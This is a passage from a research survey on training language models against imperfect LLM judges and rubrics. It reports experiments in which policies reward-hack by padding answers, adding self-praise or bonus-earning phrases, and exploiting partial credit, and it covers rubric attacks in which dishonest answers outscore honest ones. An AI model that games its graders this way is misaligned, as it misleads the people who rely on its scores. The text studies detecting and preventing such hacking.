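If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a policy's answers as unsafe, the true unsafe rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are unsafe, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 safe answers, for a total of 120.

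When most answers are safe, small errors in specificity greatly change the corrected rate. The true rate would be 6.8% with a specificity of 0.93 and 11.7% with a specificity of 0.97. Estimating specificity from 100 safe answers leaves a standard error of about two percentage points, so errors of this size are realistic. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, which is doubtful when the raters disagree.

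Published error rates can't always be used directly in the formula. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 of GPT-4o's labels and found that it had marked 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 safe ones as unsafe. These are 8.25% and 3.8% of all 400 answers, so calculating sensitivity and specificity also requires the number of answers that were unsafe. If GPT-4o flagged about 75 of the 400, in line with its overall rate of 18.7%, then 60 flags were correct and 93 answers were unsafe. Its sensitivity would be about 65%, and the true unsafe rate about 23%.

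The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on new answers as on the ones people checked. Training against the judge breaks that assumption because it discourages the unsafe answers the judge catches but not the ones it misses. Suppose that after training, 80 answers in 1,000 are unsafe, but the judge now catches only 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 46 safe answers, it flags 6.2% of all answers. Using the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula would give a corrected rate of 1.6%, although the true rate is 8%.

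The correction stays valid only if people label a fresh random sample of the new policy's answers, including those the judge passed. Using a separate judge for evaluation is cheaper than this labeling. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, trained policies with rewards from Llama 3.1 8B and measured harm with GPT-4.1 mini. As in Meta's factuality experiments, a separate judge helps only if the two judges miss different problems.

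Besides missing subtle harm, a safety judge can give good scores to useless answers. Li and colleagues tried to make a model safer by altering its internal activations while it wrote. On 20 prompts, the strongest version cut the share of answers the judge rated unsafe from 80% to 15%. When the researchers read the answers, they found repetitive or off-topic text, which the judge had probably rated safe because it contained nothing anyone could use.

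## Training against a fallible judge in experiments of 2026

In 2026 several groups tested how reliable a judge remains when models are trained on its scores. They trained small models on rubric scores from one judge, then graded the results with other models whose verdicts did not affect the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate two sources of error. A judge can credit an answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or it can apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important. A better judge should reduce mistaken credit, but it can't add the criteria missing from the rubric.

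### Two training judges and a panel

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers.

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority verdict on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were passing criteria it should have failed, a kind of error that a policy can exploit. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

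To see how much of the policy's progress was real, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to credit. They did this every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The table gives an invented example for one medical answer.

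| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, 25 steps ago | Training judge, now | Panel models that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Gives the dose and how often to take it | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Warns people with kidney disease | 3 | Not met | Met | 2 |
| Recommends a follow-up visit | 3 | Met | Met | 3 |

The newly credited criteria are the drug, the dose and the kidney warning, which have a total weight of 12. The calculation leaves out the follow-up visit because the judge had already credited it. The dose, with a weight of 4, is the only newly credited criterion that all three panel models reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The measure is conservative because it does not count the kidney warning as exploited, even though two of the three models reject it.

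With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini.

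Some increase might occur even in a healthy run, because mistakes could make up more of the new credits once a policy meets the easy criteria. But the panel's scores also stopped improving. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing. HealthBench scores also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

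This is a mild case of the rise and fall that OpenAI researchers measured with reward models in 2022. By rubric scores, the later part of training against the weaker judge brought no improvement and reversed about a fifth of the gain on HealthBench.

A conventional test of the judges would not have predicted such different outcomes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using answers from older GPT-4 models. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 score of about 80 in both subjects, level with the panel models, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-4o-mini was four to six points behind on this test, but it gave about seven times as many mistaken credits during training.

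### Three kinds of mistaken credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 mistaken credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three groups. To illustrate the groups, suppose a criterion for the question about mouldy bathroom tiles requires the answer to warn against mixing bleach with vinegar and to explain that the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

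In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by giving the warning without the explanation. In another 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state. An answer that recommends using one cleaning product at a time might earn such credit because the judge can infer the rest. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a warning about bleach and ammonia in place of one about bleach and vinegar.

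These proportions barely changed between judges, between subjects or over the course of training. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake as GPT-4o-mini, but far fewer. Partial credit was the most common mistake, even though the grading instructions told the judge to fail any criterion the answer didn't fully meet. Repeating that instruction more firmly seems unlikely to help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might help, but the experiment didn't try it.

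### A worse answer with a better score

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them.

The panel's ratings without the rubrics show where the trained model lost ground.

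| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, instead of GPT-4o-mini more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science. But even the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original version when the judge had no rubric.

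The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. When a language model sorted 12,956 of the criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or leaving something out.

The policy accordingly met more of the inclusion criteria, with the share rising from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Meta's factuality reward had similarly encouraged padding with true but irrelevant claims.

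The lower rating for factual correctness does not necessarily mean that a larger share of the claims was false. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but their error rate was almost unrelated to the number of criteria they met. The rating depended on the number of errors, and an answer with five or more false claims got the lowest mark regardless of length, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would score lower.

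The panel was also told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many readers would agree with that, but it gave even the judges without a rubric some guidance, which worked against the trained model. Conciseness fell so much that the model would probably have lost some of its appeal even without this instruction.

On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, from 4.64 to 4.41, while its HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. A model can therefore improve substantially on a respected medical benchmark even when strong judges consider its answers slightly worse.

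All of these comparisons use models as the reference, and the panel may share blind spots with the judges it was checking. The experts checked verdicts on single criteria but did not judge which whole answer was better. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the effects could change in repeated runs. The explanation based on rubric weights also rests on a correlation. Testing it would require training a second policy with more weight on avoiding faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work.

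### Adding a known bias to find when hacking starts

An ordinary judge has many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

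reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers can then see whether the policy's reward is rising because of better answers or because of the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In each run the bonus rewarded one of four features: particular words, a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. The bonus for particular words favoured "empower" in VerInstruct and closing phrases such as "feel free" in HealthBench.

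They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
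| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly closing | None seen | – |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | None seen | – |

Most of these dates are fairly precise, but the fixed format spread gradually, so its start could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold.

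Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how often each feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps. The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 20% of successful answers contain self-praise, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If 32% of unsuccessful answers do, the odds are 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. The odds ratio is then 0.25/0.47, or 0.53.

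The ordinary reward does little to discourage a feature with a ratio near or above 1, which may even spread along with good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the reward for quality initially discouraged it. The relationship also held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

Six runs are not much evidence, though, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. A policy can't get a bonus for something it never writes, so a very rare feature could take a long time to spread even with a ratio of 1. Wang and colleagues suggest rarity as the reason two runs showed no hacking, and think longer training might have produced it. Frequency could also explain part of the pattern in the other six runs.

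Once hacking started, the feature usually became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The fixed format was again the exception, probably because it was hard for such a small model to write. Qwen3-4B produced it in 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

Self-praise started late but still did harm. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7 and one trained without an added bias scored 33.3. Training with the word or format bonus reduced the score to 27.3, and training with the self-praise bonus reduced it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. The policies that exploited the word and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the original, but the one that exploited the self-praise bonus scored 36.1.

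A general benchmark could miss the problem. On Arena Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without an added bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the habits the policy learned from the bonus also raise its score from the benchmark's judge.

They used the same runs to test an automated detector. It reads samples from the training log, proposes a shortcut the policy might be taking, and searches for the step at which the shortcut began to spread. It had access to the total reward but not the bonus. The detector found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began to spread were on average 20 steps from the reference dates. A simpler monitor that checked 16 evenly spaced steps missed it in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false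 alarm.

Hacking is easier to study in CHERRL than in practice because the bonus is large and depends on one feature that a judge can readily detect. The "ordinary" score also comes from the same model as the bonus, Qwen3.5-27B, and has its own biases.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Stopping early would avoid some of the damage, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, that score was still at or near its highest when training ended. Checking with the panel would work, but three frontier models would have to grade every criterion.

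Their cheaper alternative uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The team then calculates how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap in log probability is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08. The policy's answers without the rubric are now closer to those it would give with it. When the gap stops shrinking, further training is no longer bringing them closer.

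Answers written with the rubric in view are a good training target, at least as measured by the rubric. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 in medicine when the model could see the criteria, whereas the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without them.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. This was an independent check, because none of the panel's models had served as a training judge. But the benefit was modest. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, which covered three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while relying on the training judge lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

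The signal also cannot detect what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the signal kept improving until late in training, although the panel without a rubric preferred the original model.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead change the reward during training, randomly removing some of a rubric's criteria at each step and scoring answers on the rest. If a policy learns to satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, that trick no longer earns a reward at every step.

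The judge must score all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria. Suppose two identical answers both meet criteria 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4. If the judge scored one on criteria 1 and 2 and the other on 3 and 4, they would get 1 and 0, and GRPO would treat one as much better than the other. Using one selection of criteria for each group of answers prevents this. The method needs no extra judge calls.

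GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policies every 20 steps on prompts they had not trained on. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, and the science test was ResearchQA. Without dropout, the medical score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

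The table shows Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

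Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped at each step. Dropout barely raised the peaks, so a developer who stopped the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have had a science model scoring 67.5%, higher than any of these late averages. Dropout is most useful when a developer cannot afford the outside judge needed to find that checkpoint.

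In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers gave an even lower score, 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens random dropout. If each of two near-duplicates has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also grouped similar criteria and removed each group as a unit, which raises the chance of removing both to 50%. In their main comparison, this added another 0.8 to 2.8 points in every setting.

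That comparison is less reliable than it looks because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was the 4B medical policy, which had two runs with each kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout at 50% scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while training without dropout scored 23.2%, so the benefit shown in the table did not appear in the repeat. The 2.8-point advantage for grouping comes from the later pair of runs, and in the earlier pair grouping scored 1.1 points lower. The science results for the 8B policy are more convincing because they are larger, but they also need repeating.

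Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from a different company than the training judge, so it probably has different biases. But it still graded with rubrics and may not have penalised the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel disliked.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for a judge's weaknesses before a policy can exploit them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, wrote 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support. An honest answer has to explain the problem.

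One task requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although its documents contain no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

For each task, a model wrote a rubric without any hint that the question was unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score well on that rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer and an honest one. Opus 5 also checked its answer against a prepared list of claims that the evidence did not allow. A rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

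On 150 of the tasks, the failure rate for rubrics from 11 models ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of these 45 tasks, and rubrics from seven of the 11 models failed more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can give an attacker a list of false claims to make.

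Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Rubrics based on the prepared lists of forbidden claims never failed on the 45 hard tasks. This shows better rubrics are possible, but the result was nearly guaranteed because the checker used the same lists.

The choice of checker affected the failure rate more than the added instruction did. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Opus 5 checked for dishonesty, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher rated 40 answers without seeing Opus 5's verdicts and agreed with it on 38, which is reassuring, but the test was too small to settle which checker was right. The failure rates are therefore more useful for comparing rubrics under one checker than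 for estimating how often rubrics fail.

A policy may also never find an answer that a determined attacker would find. In a small test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. None of the answers was honest in five of the tasks, but in the other 13 the highest-scoring answer was always honest. But reinforcement learning searches much harder than a choice among five answers, and Qin and colleagues did not train a policy.

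Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to repair rubrics as well as test them. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the faulty answer scores lower and a reviewer finds the useful criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

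In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks for that error. Each criterion must also cover only one requirement, which should reduce the partial credit that was common in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual faulty answer. The average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics.

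The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and compared five ways of writing the rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. With them, the smallest policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%. The best competing method reached 22.8%.

GPT-4.1 judged these results, while GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. Because both models come from the same family, GPT-4.1 was a weaker check than Claude was for Rubric Dropout. Yang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. It rests mainly on the policies' good results after corrections for length and formatting. A direct test would compare the training judge's scores with an outside judge's throughout a run.
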